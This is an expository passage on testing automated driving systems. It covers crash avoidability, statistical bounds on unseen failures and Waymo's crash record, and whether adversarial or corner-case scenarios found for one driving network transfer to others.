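Whether the tested system could have avoided a crash is a better test of failure than who was to blame. Li and colleagues argue that a crash with a car that unexpectedly runs a stop sign should not count as a failure of the tested system. Zhang and colleagues are stricter and hold that an ADS must tolerate a certain amount of misbehaviour by others. Their view is more convincing for road safety, because a careful driver often brakes for somebody else's mistake. If the tested car had time to stop and did not, the tester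 has learned something about that car, whoever was at fault.

Testers can check whether a crash was avoidable by running the same scenario with a reference driver, a simpler program that knows the other vehicles' future paths. If the reference driver avoids the crash, the tested system has failed a solvable scenario. If the reference driver also crashes, the result is inconclusive, because it may not be good enough. Discarding all such scenarios would remove some of the hardest solvable ones.

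Tests can also be too easy. Suppose two cars approach a merge at the same speed, and they collide if both are within five metres of the merge point at the same time. If one starts more than ten metres further from that point than the other, they miss each other even if the tested car ignores the traffic. Li and colleagues therefore count a pass only if the tested car had to change its speed to avoid failing.

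### Eight systems that failed easier tests

For their own experiments, Li and colleagues chose situations simple enough to calculate whether a safe response exists. The tested car must give way at a junction, a merge or a lane change. Another car approaches at the speed limit $v_l$, and a stationary vehicle blocks the road beyond the point where their paths meet. The tested car can wait, or it can go first if it reaches that point before the other car and can then stop behind the stationary vehicle. The shortest distances at which going first is safe are the critical values

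$$\hat{x}_a = T(x_e, v_e)\, v_l, \qquad \hat{x}_f = B(V(x_e, v_e)).$$

Here $\hat{x}_a$ is the approaching car's distance from the meeting point, and $\hat{x}_f$ is the stationary vehicle's distance from it. The tested car starts $x_e$ metres from the meeting point at speed $v_e$, arrives after time $T$ at speed $V$, and needs distance $B$ to brake from that speed.

For example, a tested car that starts 12 metres away at 5 metres per second and accelerates gently arrives after two seconds at 7 metres per second. If the speed limit is 13 metres per second, $\hat{x}_a$ is 26 metres. If the tested car brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared, $\hat{x}_f$ is 7 metres. A real test needs a margin for the length of the vehicles. If the approaching car is more than 31.2 metres away, the tested car can go first without accelerating, so passing such a test proves little.

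Li and colleagues tested eight openly available driving systems in simulation at a range of distances around the critical values. Four were modular (Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL) and four were end-to-end (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive). Most failures occurred near the critical values, where a system wrongly judged that it could go first. At junctions with yield signs, Transfuser failed in this way in 71.5 per cent of the tests.

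Five of the systems also failed tests that were easier than ones they had passed, because both other vehicles were at least as far away:

| System | Situation | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Lane change | 3.9% |
| InterFuser | Merge | 1.7% |
| InterFuser | Lane change | 3.8% |
| MILE | Junction with traffic lights | 7.3% |
| Transfuser | Merge | 4.2% |
| LMDrive | Merge | 4.9% |

A system that shows no such failures is not necessarily consistent. Autoware, for example, never completed a lane change from any of its four starting positions, so it had no passes to compare with easier tests.

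For the systems in the table, passing the worst case does not guarantee passing milder tests, although engineers often infer that it does. A pass at $\hat{x}_a = 26$ and $\hat{x}_f = 7$ metres therefore does not cover every test with longer distances, and a tester also has to sample the easier region. If 5 per cent of the easier tests fail at scattered points, ten random checks have about a 60 per cent chance of finding none of these failures. A search that keeps moving towards greater danger would leave the easier region early.

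Changes that should make no difference can affect the outcome. LMDrive merged ahead of a car that was 35 metres from the merge point. When the testers added a second car behind the first, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass.

A system can also pass a test but fail one that starts partway through it, at the same speed and with the same distance remaining. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when the test started at that speed than when the car had slowed to it from 30, and Autoware needed 22.1 metres more. Seven of the eight systems were inconsistent in this way when braking, and all eight when accelerating. One possible reason is that a car already braking has pressure in its brakes, while a car that starts the test at 27.5 has yet to build it up. If so, position and speed do not fully describe the starting state.

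Li and colleagues conclude that developers should design driving systems to be consistent, and they doubt that this is possible for end-to-end networks. The results support the warning about worst-case tests, but they can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur in traffic, because the tests clustered around difficult distances and the systems were open software rather than commercial driverless services.

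### Scenarios from language models and learned worlds

All these programs vary scenarios that people have described in advance, but computers can also build scenarios from text. Gambi and colleagues, cited by Cheng et al., turned police crash reports into simulations. A tester can also give a large language model a crash report or a sentence such as "a worker holding a stop sign steps into the lane", together with the simulator's scenario format. The model writes a scenario file, the simulator runs it, and the model uses any error messages to correct the file. The search loop can then vary the distances and speeds.

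Generating scenarios with a model makes it easier to test unusual relations between ordinary things, such as a stop sign in a worker's hand, which a table of attributes tends to omit. However, the model may produce physically implausible scenarios, such as a car that accelerates from rest to 20 metres per second in one second, which requires more than twice the acceleration of gravity. It may also lack variety, producing a hundred versions of the same familiar accident when asked for a hundred scenarios.

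A learned world model replaces part of the simulator. It is a network trained on recorded drives to generate the next sensor data from the preceding data and the car's actions. GAIA-2, which the British company Wayve presented in 2025, generates matching video for several cameras and lets the user set the weather, the road and the positions of other vehicles. Waymo's World Model, announced in February 2026, also generates lidar data. Such models can supply the images that an end-to-end network needs, whereas BehAVExplor bypassed the cameras. However, the tested car may fail because of an error in the generated video, for example if a child vanishes for three frames behind a lamp post.

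Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification*, reviewed 110 studies and list the realism of scenarios among the limitations that researchers discuss. Testers can check different aspects of it:

- **Physics:** a program rejects vehicles that overlap, leave the road without cause or exceed the grip of their tyres. AdvSim, for example, alters the paths of recorded traffic within physical limits.
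- **Statistics:** the speeds, gaps and manoeuvres in the generated traffic should occur about as often as in recordings. The comparison of simulated and real cut-outs by Mühlenstädt and Bause is a check of this kind.
- **Images:** a program compares the average and spread of the features of generated and recorded images. A child who vanishes for three frames barely changes these figures.
- **Replay:** the generator recreates a recorded drive, and the driving system should respond as it did on the road.

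The statistical checks can discard corner cases because they favour scenarios that resemble ordinary traffic. A filter that removes the least typical 1 per cent of scenarios may remove the worker with the stop sign along with the impossible acceleration. Physical limits and a reference driver are better filters because they exclude impossible or unsurvivable scenarios but keep rare ones. Some teams also use language models to decide which vehicle caused a crash, but Li and colleagues warn that the models' answers can differ from human judgement. A person should therefore watch at least a sample of both the failures and the scenarios that the filters rejected.

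## Estimating what testing has not yet found

A developer deciding whether to release a car has to consider the failures that no test has found, as well as those found by searching in simulation. ISO 21448 classes the scenarios that cause these undiscovered failures as unknown and hazardous, and nobody can count them directly. Testers can still estimate how often serious failures might occur, and how often a car will meet a type of situation missing from their records.

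### Miles without a fatal crash

Suppose a car has a fatal crash with probability $r$ on each mile. The probability of driving $n$ miles without one is

$$(1-r)^n \approx e^{-rn}.$$

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below $r$, the tester needs a distance that a car with rate $r$ would complete without a fatal crash only 5 per cent of the time. Setting $e^{-rn} = 0.05$ gives

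$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After $n$ miles without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that they would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they match the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Injuries are more common, so fewer miles are needed to bound their rate. RAND, Kalra and Paddock's institute, gives a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for 2013, which would require about 3.9 million miles without an injury.

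The safer a country's roads are, the farther an automated vehicle must drive to show that it is at least as safe. *Introducing edge cases* (Kalisvaart, 2021) gives a German figure of one death per 226 million kilometres. By the rule of three, a vehicle would have to drive 678 million kilometres without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. The average German driver covers 0.7 million kilometres in a lifetime.

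One fatal crash during the test raises the American requirement from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Showing that a car is better than human drivers by a set margin takes many more miles. According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), RAND calculated 5 billion miles for a 20 per cent improvement, Volvo 5 billion for 50 per cent and Mobileye 30 billion for 99.9 per cent. The paper argues that the Gaussian distribution, which all three used, is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and it proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes.

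The bound applies to the average over all the miles driven. If only 1 per cent of the 275 million miles were in heavy rain, the bound for heavy rain alone would be 109 deaths per 100 million miles, a hundred times higher.

Strictly, the bound also applies only to the software that drove those miles. An update can introduce a fault, as Waymo's August 2025 release did in how its vehicles responded to school buses. If a release has driven 5 million miles without a fatality, its own record gives an upper bound of 60 deaths per 100 million miles, no matter how far earlier releases drove.

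Developers have other evidence about a new release, such as simulations and the record of the previous version. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence developers already had. Suppose they are 90 per cent confident that the rate is 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles and see a 10 per cent chance that it is 5. After 50 million miles without a fatality, the probability they give the higher rate falls to about 1 per cent. If they start only 50 per cent confident in the lower rate, it falls to 8 per cent. This approach needs fewer miles, but the result depends on a starting confidence that somebody has to justify again after each update.

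### Types of situation seen only once

A different method estimates how often a car will meet something new, whether or not it leads to a crash. It needs a record of encounters sorted into types, such as "cyclist overtakes on the right". The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next encounter is of an unseen type as

$$\hat{P}_{new} = \frac{N_1}{n},$$

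where $n$ is the number of encounters and $N_1$ the number of types that occur exactly once among them.

If a tester removes one encounter at random from a record of $n$ encounters, its type disappears from the record only if that type occurred once. The chance of this is $N_1/n$, where $N_1$ is the number of types that occurred exactly once. Because the removed encounter is a fair substitute for the next one, $N_1/n$ also estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a type not yet recorded.

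If 15 types occur exactly once in 10,000 encounters, an estimated 0.15 per cent of future encounters will be of types not yet seen, or about 150 of the next 100,000. These need not be 150 different types, since one new type may turn up many times. The estimate is rough, because the count of 15 could easily have been 10 or 20 by chance. The estimate also doesn't measure danger. If the car mishandled one in 50 of the unfamiliar encounters, it would fail in three of the 150.

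### Scenario types as coupons

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) wanted a rule for when to stop collecting data. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, they treat data collection as a coupon collector's problem, like filling a football sticker album when some stickers are rarer than others.

Their method starts with the scenario types in the recorded data and the frequency of each. It adds one hypothetical undiscovered type with probability $p_{new}$ and scales the other probabilities down so that the total is still 1. A program then draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared, and repeats this many times. The result is the number of scenarios needed to see all the types with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent:

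| Recorded traffic | Known types | $p_{new}$ = 0.001 | $p_{new}$ = 0.0001 | $p_{new}$ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, early in the collection | 15 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| City, early in the collection | 6 | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| City, late in the collection | 30 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |

Most of the figures are close to $3/p_{new}$, as the rule of three predicts, because when the hypothetical type is much rarer than the others, the program spends nearly all its time waiting for it to appear. The 332,544 should therefore be about 300,000, and the article does not explain the difference. The late city collection needs far more scenarios in the first column because it already contains types with a probability of only 0.0001.

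In one example, a test team has collected 50,000 motorway scenarios and needs 46,561 to find a scenario type of probability 0.0001 with 99 per cent probability. Hauer and colleagues conclude that the team's list of types is complete down to that probability. A type ten times rarer would require 512,982 scenarios, so the team would have to keep collecting. Hauer and colleagues concede that it is hard to choose $p_{new}$, the assumed probability of an undiscovered type, in advance. Of the four distributions in their experiments, only the early city distribution comes from real driving data, and the other three are fictional.

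The conclusion also applies only to a single missing type. A hundred missing types, each with a probability just under 0.0001, would together make up almost 1 per cent of encounters. Testers can bound the total by fixing the list of types first and then recording new encounters. If 30,000 new encounters all fit the list, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.01 per cent for all missing types combined.

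Hauer and colleagues point out that a complete list of scenario types does not show whether the tests cover enough variations of each type. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) ask whether scenarios taken from driving data cover all relevant aspects of a system's ODD. This matters legally because a proposed framework for approving driving systems requires test scenarios that cover the ODD adequately. But even if 500 recorded cut-ins include every listed road layout and level of rain, they might not include a gap shorter than eight metres.

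### Power cuts, snow and finer types

All these estimates assume that encounters are independent, but a single event can produce many encounters. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* reports that hundreds of Waymo cars stalled across San Francisco during a power cut in December. The fleet's record might have contained no such outage one day and hundreds of encounters with it the next. A type recorded hundreds of times adds nothing to $N_1$, even if all the encounters came from one event.

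Counting days instead of encounters reduces this problem. Suppose the 10,000 encounters took place over 100 days, and besides the 15 types seen once, another 25 occurred several times but only on one day each. That makes 40 types that were each seen on only one day. Dividing by 100 days gives an expected 0.4 new types per day.

The methods also assume that the driving environment stays the same. Hauer and colleagues warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios that occur in the mountains. The cities in Waymo's crash statistics get little or no snow, but in July 2026 Waymo announced that it would soon drive in Denver without a human specialist. Counts of rare scenario types in Phoenix cannot be used to estimate how many new types will appear in a Denver winter.

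The choice of types affects the result even if the traffic never changes. Ten encounters are enough to demonstrate this:

| How the tester sorts the encounters | Types and number of encounters | Types seen once | Good-Turing estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By event | Pedestrian crosses 6, car cuts in 4 | 0 | 0% |
| By event and light | Pedestrian by day 5, at night 1; cut-in by day 3, at night 1 | 2 | 20% |
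| By event, light and rain | Pedestrian on a dry day 4, rainy day 1, dry night 1; cut-in on a dry day 2, rainy day 1, dry night 1 | 4 | 40% |

If the tester describes encounters in enough detail, such as the colour of a pedestrian's coat, every encounter becomes its own type and the estimate reaches 100 per cent. Splitting types cannot lower the estimate, because a type seen once is still seen once after any split.

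None of these estimates is wrong, but they measure different things. Coarse types group a child running out from between two vans with every other crossing pedestrian, while under a very fine division most new types are harmless. The most useful division also depends on the car, so it may change when the network is retrained. Two estimates are comparable only if the testers sorted their encounters by the same rules.

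### Koopman's heavy tail

Finding new types helps only if fixing them removes a worthwhile share of the risk. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles and fix every kind of surprise they see. In the first world there are 100 kinds of surprise, and in the second there are 100,000. The table adds the Good-Turing estimate to Koopman's example, with all kinds equally likely:

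| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between encounters with any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | Practically all | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Practically none | About 990 |
| Chance that the next surprise is of an unseen kind | Almost 0% | 99% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Billions | 1.01 million |

In the second world, the developers make about a thousand successful repairs and the car is only 1 per cent better. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because the rare kinds together make up much of the total. Koopman put a question mark after the term "heavy tail" on his slide. A developer could investigate whether real traffic resembles the second world by counting how many of the surprises in a fleet's records have occurred only once.

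The example assumes that each repair fixes one kind of surprise. A car that learns to stop for any large object in its path no longer needs separate repairs for bears, sofas and mattresses. Suppose the 100,000 kinds form groups of 50, and one repair fixes a whole group. A billion miles would then reveal about 39 per cent of the groups, and the distance between surprises would rise to 1.65 million miles, compared with 1.01 million when each repair fixes only one kind. That is still far below the distance in the first world. Repairs can also fail, and Koopman suspects that bad behaviour is particularly hard to train out of end-to-end networks.

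*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a car must be able to detect a surprise and remain safe. Koopman's later talk, *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026), relies on remote assistants for this. The car still has to recognise that it needs help, and the assistant can be wrong, as in the school-bus incident of January 2026.

Tech Brew (2026) points out that many robotaxi mishaps, including those at school buses, happen in relatively common situations rather than in the tail. More careful testing of ordinary traffic would help prevent these even if the tail were very heavy.

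### Serious crashes in Waymo's fleet

If rare surprises caused frequent serious crashes, a large driverless fleet should have had many by now. Waymo publishes a comparison that covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The rates are vehicles in crashes per million miles, regardless of fault:

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference | Fewer crashes than expected |
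|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 55 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 357 |

The reduction varies by crash type. Injury crashes with pedestrians were 93 per cent less frequent and those between vehicles at junctions 96 per cent, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48 per cent less frequent.

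Waymo made this comparison itself and has an interest in the outcome. The crash counts come from reports that the company must file with NHTSA, and other researchers can download the data. Peer-reviewed articles describe the method. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) reports that Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon outside the company, found 91 per cent fewer serious crashes in the data up to mid-2025, which covered nearly 100 million miles. His result supports the arithmetic, but it is not a separate measurement because he used Waymo's figures.

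The human rates come from police reports in the same areas. They exclude motorways and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They are not adjusted for the time of day, because nobody has suitable figures for human mileage. Many human crashes go unreported to police, and Waymo corrects for this only in the figures for any reported injury, so the other two rows may understate the difference.

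Some of the figures for single cities are much weaker evidence than they appear. Waymo's table lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where Waymo had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance, and a fleet with the human crash rate would have had none about 15 per cent of the time. The rule of three gives an upper bound on Waymo's rate of 0.35 serious crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. The Los Angeles figure is stronger evidence, because human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes there and Waymo again had none.

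The 271.3 million miles do not meet Kalra and Paddock's test, although the distance is almost the same as theirs. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately. It also combines the miles from all its software releases, because dividing them would leave too few for each. Vehicles running a new release would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash just to show, on that release's own record, that its serious-crash rate is below the human average. At 2 million miles a week, that would take seven weeks, whereas the first known school-bus violation by a vehicle running the August 2025 release came in less than five weeks.

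That violation would not appear in the table, because nobody was hurt. Koopman and Widen therefore treat driving better than humans as one of several criteria, which also include avoiding negligent driving and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman also objects to comparing driving in low-risk conditions with averages that include high-risk ones. Waymo's local benchmark partly addresses this objection, but Quartz (2026) reports that analysts are concerned that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads.

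The fleet's record limits how much harm rare situations can be causing on these streets. The table implies about three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles. Allowing for chance, the average rate for the period was no more than one per 35 million miles, compared with about one per 5 million for human drivers. The total includes crashes in situations that nobody had foreseen. It also reflects the benefits of remote assistance and of staying within the ODD, so it describes the whole service and not the driving software alone.

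A low crash rate is still compatible with a heavy tail. Koopman's argument is about how slowly repairs reduce the remaining risk, which may already be small. If a car meets one surprise every million miles, a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week meets two a week, and a fleet ten times as large meets twenty. In the scenario with 100,000 kinds of surprise, nearly all of these would be new to the engineers, even if few hurt anyone.

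## Whether findings transfer between networks

Transfer is the extent to which a test finding about one system holds for another. A failure that took weeks to find would be more useful if other teams could use it. If one detector misses a man on an electric scooter at dusk, the developers of another network will want to know whether theirs misses him too. The first team faces the same question after retraining its own detector.

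### Same input, same situation, same method

People can mean three different things when they say that a finding transfers:

- The same input fails on the other network. The picture of the man on the scooter defeats both detectors.
- The same kind of situation is hard for the other network. It often misses scooter riders at dusk, though perhaps in other pictures.
- The same test method finds the other network's failures, which may have nothing to do with scooters.

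Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. If two detectors each miss 30 of the same 100 scooter riders, riders are hard for both, but the detectors may have missed entirely different pictures. Both may also miss one rider whose coat blends into a hedge, even though one of them recognises the other 99. If a search program finds failures in fog for one network and in low sun for another, its success on both does not show that the networks are similar.

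To measure whether inputs transfer from network A to network B, a tester takes the $n_A$ inputs on which A fails and counts those on which B fails too, $n_{AB}$:

$$T_{A \to B} = \frac{n_{AB}}{n_A}.$$

The result is hard to interpret without B's failure rate for all 100 riders, which is 30 per cent. If B misses 9 of the 30 riders that A missed, $T$ is also 30 per cent, so A's failures don't help predict B's. If B misses 24 of them, $T$ is 80 per cent, and A's failures predict B's well.

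### Four lidar systems in one another's crashes

Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021), in *AdvSim*, made an early measurement of transfer with four driving systems that use lidar and a map. The imitation learner (IL) computes a path directly from the sensor data. NMP and P3 are end-to-end planners that also produce readable intermediate results, and PLT is modular. All four learned from the same recordings, made in several North American cities.

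The program started from a six-second recording and changed the path of one nearby vehicle, within limits on its acceleration and steering. It then simulated the lidar data that the new path would produce. It rejected any path on which the vehicle hit another road user or got in the way of the human driver's recorded route, so every scene still had a known safe solution. It used Bayesian optimisation to try 75 variants per scene, searching for collisions and for plans that strayed far from the human driver's route.

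Wang and colleagues used 409 recordings kept back from training to build one set of scenes against each of four systems, then ran every system on every set. Each column shows the system under test, and each figure is the share of scenes in which that system collided within five seconds.

| Scenes | IL | NMP | PLT | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 20.4% | 14.5% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Built against IL | 25.2% | 17.1% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
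| Built against NMP | 24.9% | 42.2% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Built against PLT | 21.2% | 21.5% | 31.6% | 13.1% |
| Built against P3 | 26.4% | 24.2% | 22.2% | 32.0% |

On average, a system's collision rate rose by 18.9 percentage points in scenes built against it, but by only 4.1 points in scenes built against another system. P3 collided in 32.0 per cent of the scenes built against it and in 6.8 per cent of those built against the imitation learner. Its rate in unmodified traffic was 8.5 per cent, so a tester who used only the imitation learner's scenes would have seen no increase in collisions. The slight drop amounts to about seven scenes and may be chance.

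The scenes built against P3 transferred best, raising the other systems' collision rates by 6 to 10 points. The imitation learner collided slightly more often in them than in scenes built against it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to P3's sturdiness, since it had the fewest collisions in ordinary traffic. A scene that makes a sturdy system collide may well be difficult for any driver. But four systems are too few to exclude other explanations, such as a shared backbone (the layers that turn sensor data into features). PLT has the same backbone as P3, and the largest transferred increase was from P3 to PLT. However, the increase from PLT to P3 was only 4.6 points, less than from NMP to P3.

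These rates are not enough to calculate $T$, because they don't include the number of scenes in which both systems failed. P3 collided in about 131 of the scenes built against it, and PLT collided in about 91 of them. The number in which both collided could be anywhere from 0 to 91, and it would be about 29 if the failures were independent. The matrix therefore shows that these scenes were harder for PLT on average, but not that PLT failed wherever P3 did.

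The tests were also open-loop. Each system received one second of lidar data and produced a five-second plan, and the simulation carried out the plan without letting the system correct it. A real car replans continually, so it would avoid some of these collisions and might get into others. The results come from a single dataset.

### Newer planners that carry out their own plans

In a closed-loop test, the car follows its own plan and receives new sensor data from wherever that plan takes it. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, two camera-based end-to-end planners. For each planner, they searched for manoeuvres by another vehicle that would cause a crash. To avoid rendering video at every step of the search, they fed the true positions of objects into a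 copy of the planner's planning layers. They kept 50 scenes per planner, computed a safe escape for each, rendered the scenes as video and retrained the planners on them.

The table gives the collision rates on NeuroNCAP, a simulator for dangerous encounters. The retrained figures are averages over three training runs.

| Training scenes added | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
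| 50 aimed at SparseDrive | 12.2% | 30.8% |
| 50 aimed at DiffusionDrive | 15.7% | 19.2% |

SparseDrive gained nearly as much from DiffusionDrive's scenes as from its own, but DiffusionDrive gained only 6.7 points from SparseDrive's scenes, compared with 18.3 from its own. One reason may be that the search found mostly cut-ins against DiffusionDrive, but a mixture of cut-ins, head-on approaches and sudden braking against SparseDrive. Both planners handle cut-ins poorly, so scenes full of them help both, while many of SparseDrive's scenes involve head-on approaches or sudden braking instead.

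This experiment measures how useful one planner's scenes are for training another. It does not report how often each planner crashes in the other's scenes, so it cannot show whether the same inputs make both fail. It is better evidence that the method works on different planners, since the original planners hit the attacking vehicle in 32 and 26 of their own 50 scenes. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) also reports that one method of generating hostile traffic, applied to more than 500 real recordings, made both UniAD and VAD drive much worse. Using their method, Li and colleagues found failures in all eight systems they tested, but the kinds of failure differed. LGSVL and LMDrive, for example, sometimes left the prescribed route at a junction.

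Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenger* that hostile manoeuvres found for one planner often transfer to others. Their program searches for a path that brings another vehicle close to the tested car without hitting it, using a scoring formula that does not involve any particular planner. In the resulting videos, the average collision rate rose from 0.29 to 3.95 per cent for UniAD, from 0.26 to 7.05 for VAD, from 0.11 to 1.03 for SparseDrive and from 0.10 to 1.67 for DiffusionDrive.

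These tests were also open-loop. When Seyam and colleagues retrained DiffusionDrive on scenes made by the same method, its open-loop collision rate on the *Challenger* videos fell from 1.67 to 0.63 per cent. In the closed-loop test, it still collided in 38.8 per cent of cases, no better than before. Findings that transfer between networks' open-loop plans, including those in Wang and colleagues' matrix, may therefore not transfer once the cars carry out their plans.

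### Walls, warning signs and cones

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned driving models on the same routes in closed-loop simulation with CARLA. In each of 100 pairs of routes, one route contains a standard CARLA situation and the other changes one thing about it, such as the look of an obstacle. The changes lowered the models' success rate by an average of 22.8 per cent. A rule-based program with full knowledge of the scene completed 95 per cent of the changed routes, so nearly all of them could be completed.

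The most detailed analysis covers the four strongest models: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. SimLingo is a vision-language model, TransFuser++ uses lidar as well as cameras, and PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects from the simulator. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine driving quality with success. When a wall blocked the road, usually one covered with a life-size photograph of a road, all four models' scores dropped from about 100 to 0. Better cameras alone would not have prevented this, because two of the models had information from other sources. All four also scored below 23 when unfamiliar objects lay in the lane.

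Other changes affected the models differently. TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0 when a building site lacked its main warning sign, while SimLingo fell only from 76 to 56. PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0 when the cones were missing but the sign remained. Snow or stickers on stop signs did not affect three of the models, but SimLingo's stopping violations rose from 6 to 33 per cent of runs.

Whether a kind of situation transfers between networks depends on how broadly the tester describes it. "Unfamiliar obstruction in the lane" was hard for all four models, but "building site without cones" was a particular weakness of PlanT 2.0. *Safe2Drive* (2026) groups its 100 scenarios under broad descriptions of work zones, jaywalking pedestrians and hidden road users. It reports that these hazards caused trouble for both models it tested, SimLingo and LEAD. This finding helps testers decide what to test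 next, but it does not identify the specific work zone in which a third model would crash.

### Patterns made to fool one network

Research on deliberate attacks tests more directly whether inputs transfer. An attacker calculates a pattern that fools one network and shows it to another. In *Off the Rails* (2026), the pattern covered the whole camera image. Patterns made for one of four planners had some effect on planners from the same family and almost none on planners from a different family. *UniAda* (2026) found only weak transfer even between CILRS and CILR, two closely related driving networks.

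Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They placed printed patterns on simulated bus shelters and billboards and tested three vision-language models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. Patterns made for one model kept 73 to 91 per cent of their success rate when used against another. One possible reason is that Fernandez and colleagues designed the patterns to work at many distances and angles, which may also make them less dependent on the details of one network. The study tested only two situations, a pedestrian crossing and a motorway.

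The paper attributes much of the transfer to related image encoders, because Dolphins and LeapVAD both use encoders based on CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, and patterns made for one affected the other more strongly. But OmniDrive has a different encoder and was almost as vulnerable as Dolphins to patterns made for other models (0.81 compared with 0.82), so the encoder can explain only a small part of the total transfer.

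These results do not cover natural corner cases. A scene such as a child in fog is not designed to exploit one network's weights, so it may be hard for many networks even if attack patterns rarely transfer between them.

### Why networks make the same mistakes

Different networks make some of the same errors on natural images. Meding and colleagues compared eleven image classifiers and found that 11.5 per cent of the photographs were misclassified by at least ten of them. If the errors were independent, this would happen with fewer than one photograph in a thousand, even if each classifier were wrong 40 per cent of the time. Some of the shared errors may come from ambiguous pictures or wrong labels, which changing the network would not fix.

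A shared backbone can also cause common failures. Developers often take a backbone that somebody else has trained on a large collection of images and add their own layers for driving. If $b$ is the backbone and $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the layers that two teams have added, the networks compute

$$f_A(x) = g_A(b(x)), \qquad f_B(x) = g_B(b(x)).$$

Suppose two teams each add their own layers to a copy of the same trained backbone $b$, which turns a scooter rider $x_1$ and a pedestrian $x_2$ into the same features, so that $b(x_1) = b(x_2)$. Each network must then give the same answer for both, so it gets at least one wrong, however good the added layers are. If one team trains its copy of the backbone further, its network may learn to tell the two apart while the other network still cannot.

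Networks trained on the same data may still respond differently to situations the data don't cover. CARLA's standard building sites have both a warning sign and cones, so a model can learn to change lanes in response to either. TransFuser++ apparently depended on the sign and PlanT 2.0 on the cones. Which cue a network adopts depends partly on its inductive bias. The four systems in *AdvSim* were also trained on the same recordings, yet most of the damage from an attack on one system did not transfer to the others.

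### Reusing a test without reusing its result

Heidecker and colleagues discuss networks that are moved to different data. They state that test results cannot be transferred and that testers must repeat the tests for each new specification, but they give no measurements to support this.

A pass by one network does not show that another will pass the same test. Three models coped with stickers on stop signs and SimLingo did not, so a pass by HiP-AD would have been no reason to skip the test for SimLingo. Failures do give some information about other networks. In the matrix of Wang and colleagues, PLT would collide in about 22 of 100 scenes built to make P3 fail, compared with 12 of 100 unmodified scenes. A team with time for only a few tests should therefore start with those that other strong systems failed. It still has to run them on its own network, because most of the scenes built to make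 P3 fail would not make PLT collide.

### After retraining

Most teams face the question of transfer when they replace a network with a retrained version. Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change to find out what it broke. In conventional software, engineers can often rerun only the tests of the functions they edited. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of work on robots and vehicles, points out that this assumes that changes have local effects, which is not true of autonomous systems. Retraining can alter every weight, and a change in one module can disturb another, as when Waymo's new prediction software affected how its cars behaved at school buses.

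Networks retrained on the same data with the same settings can still behave differently. When Seyam and colleagues retrained DiffusionDrive three times on its own 50 scenes, the collision rate averaged 19.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. A test result therefore applies to the particular network tested, and not to every network trained the same way.

Findings can still transfer when part of a network is left unchanged. Seyam and colleagues froze the perception layers and retrained only the planning layers. The frozen layers give the same output as before for the same recorded image, so earlier tests of perception on recordings remain valid. In a complete drive, however, the new planner may brake sooner or take another line, and the perception layers then receive images that no earlier test contained.

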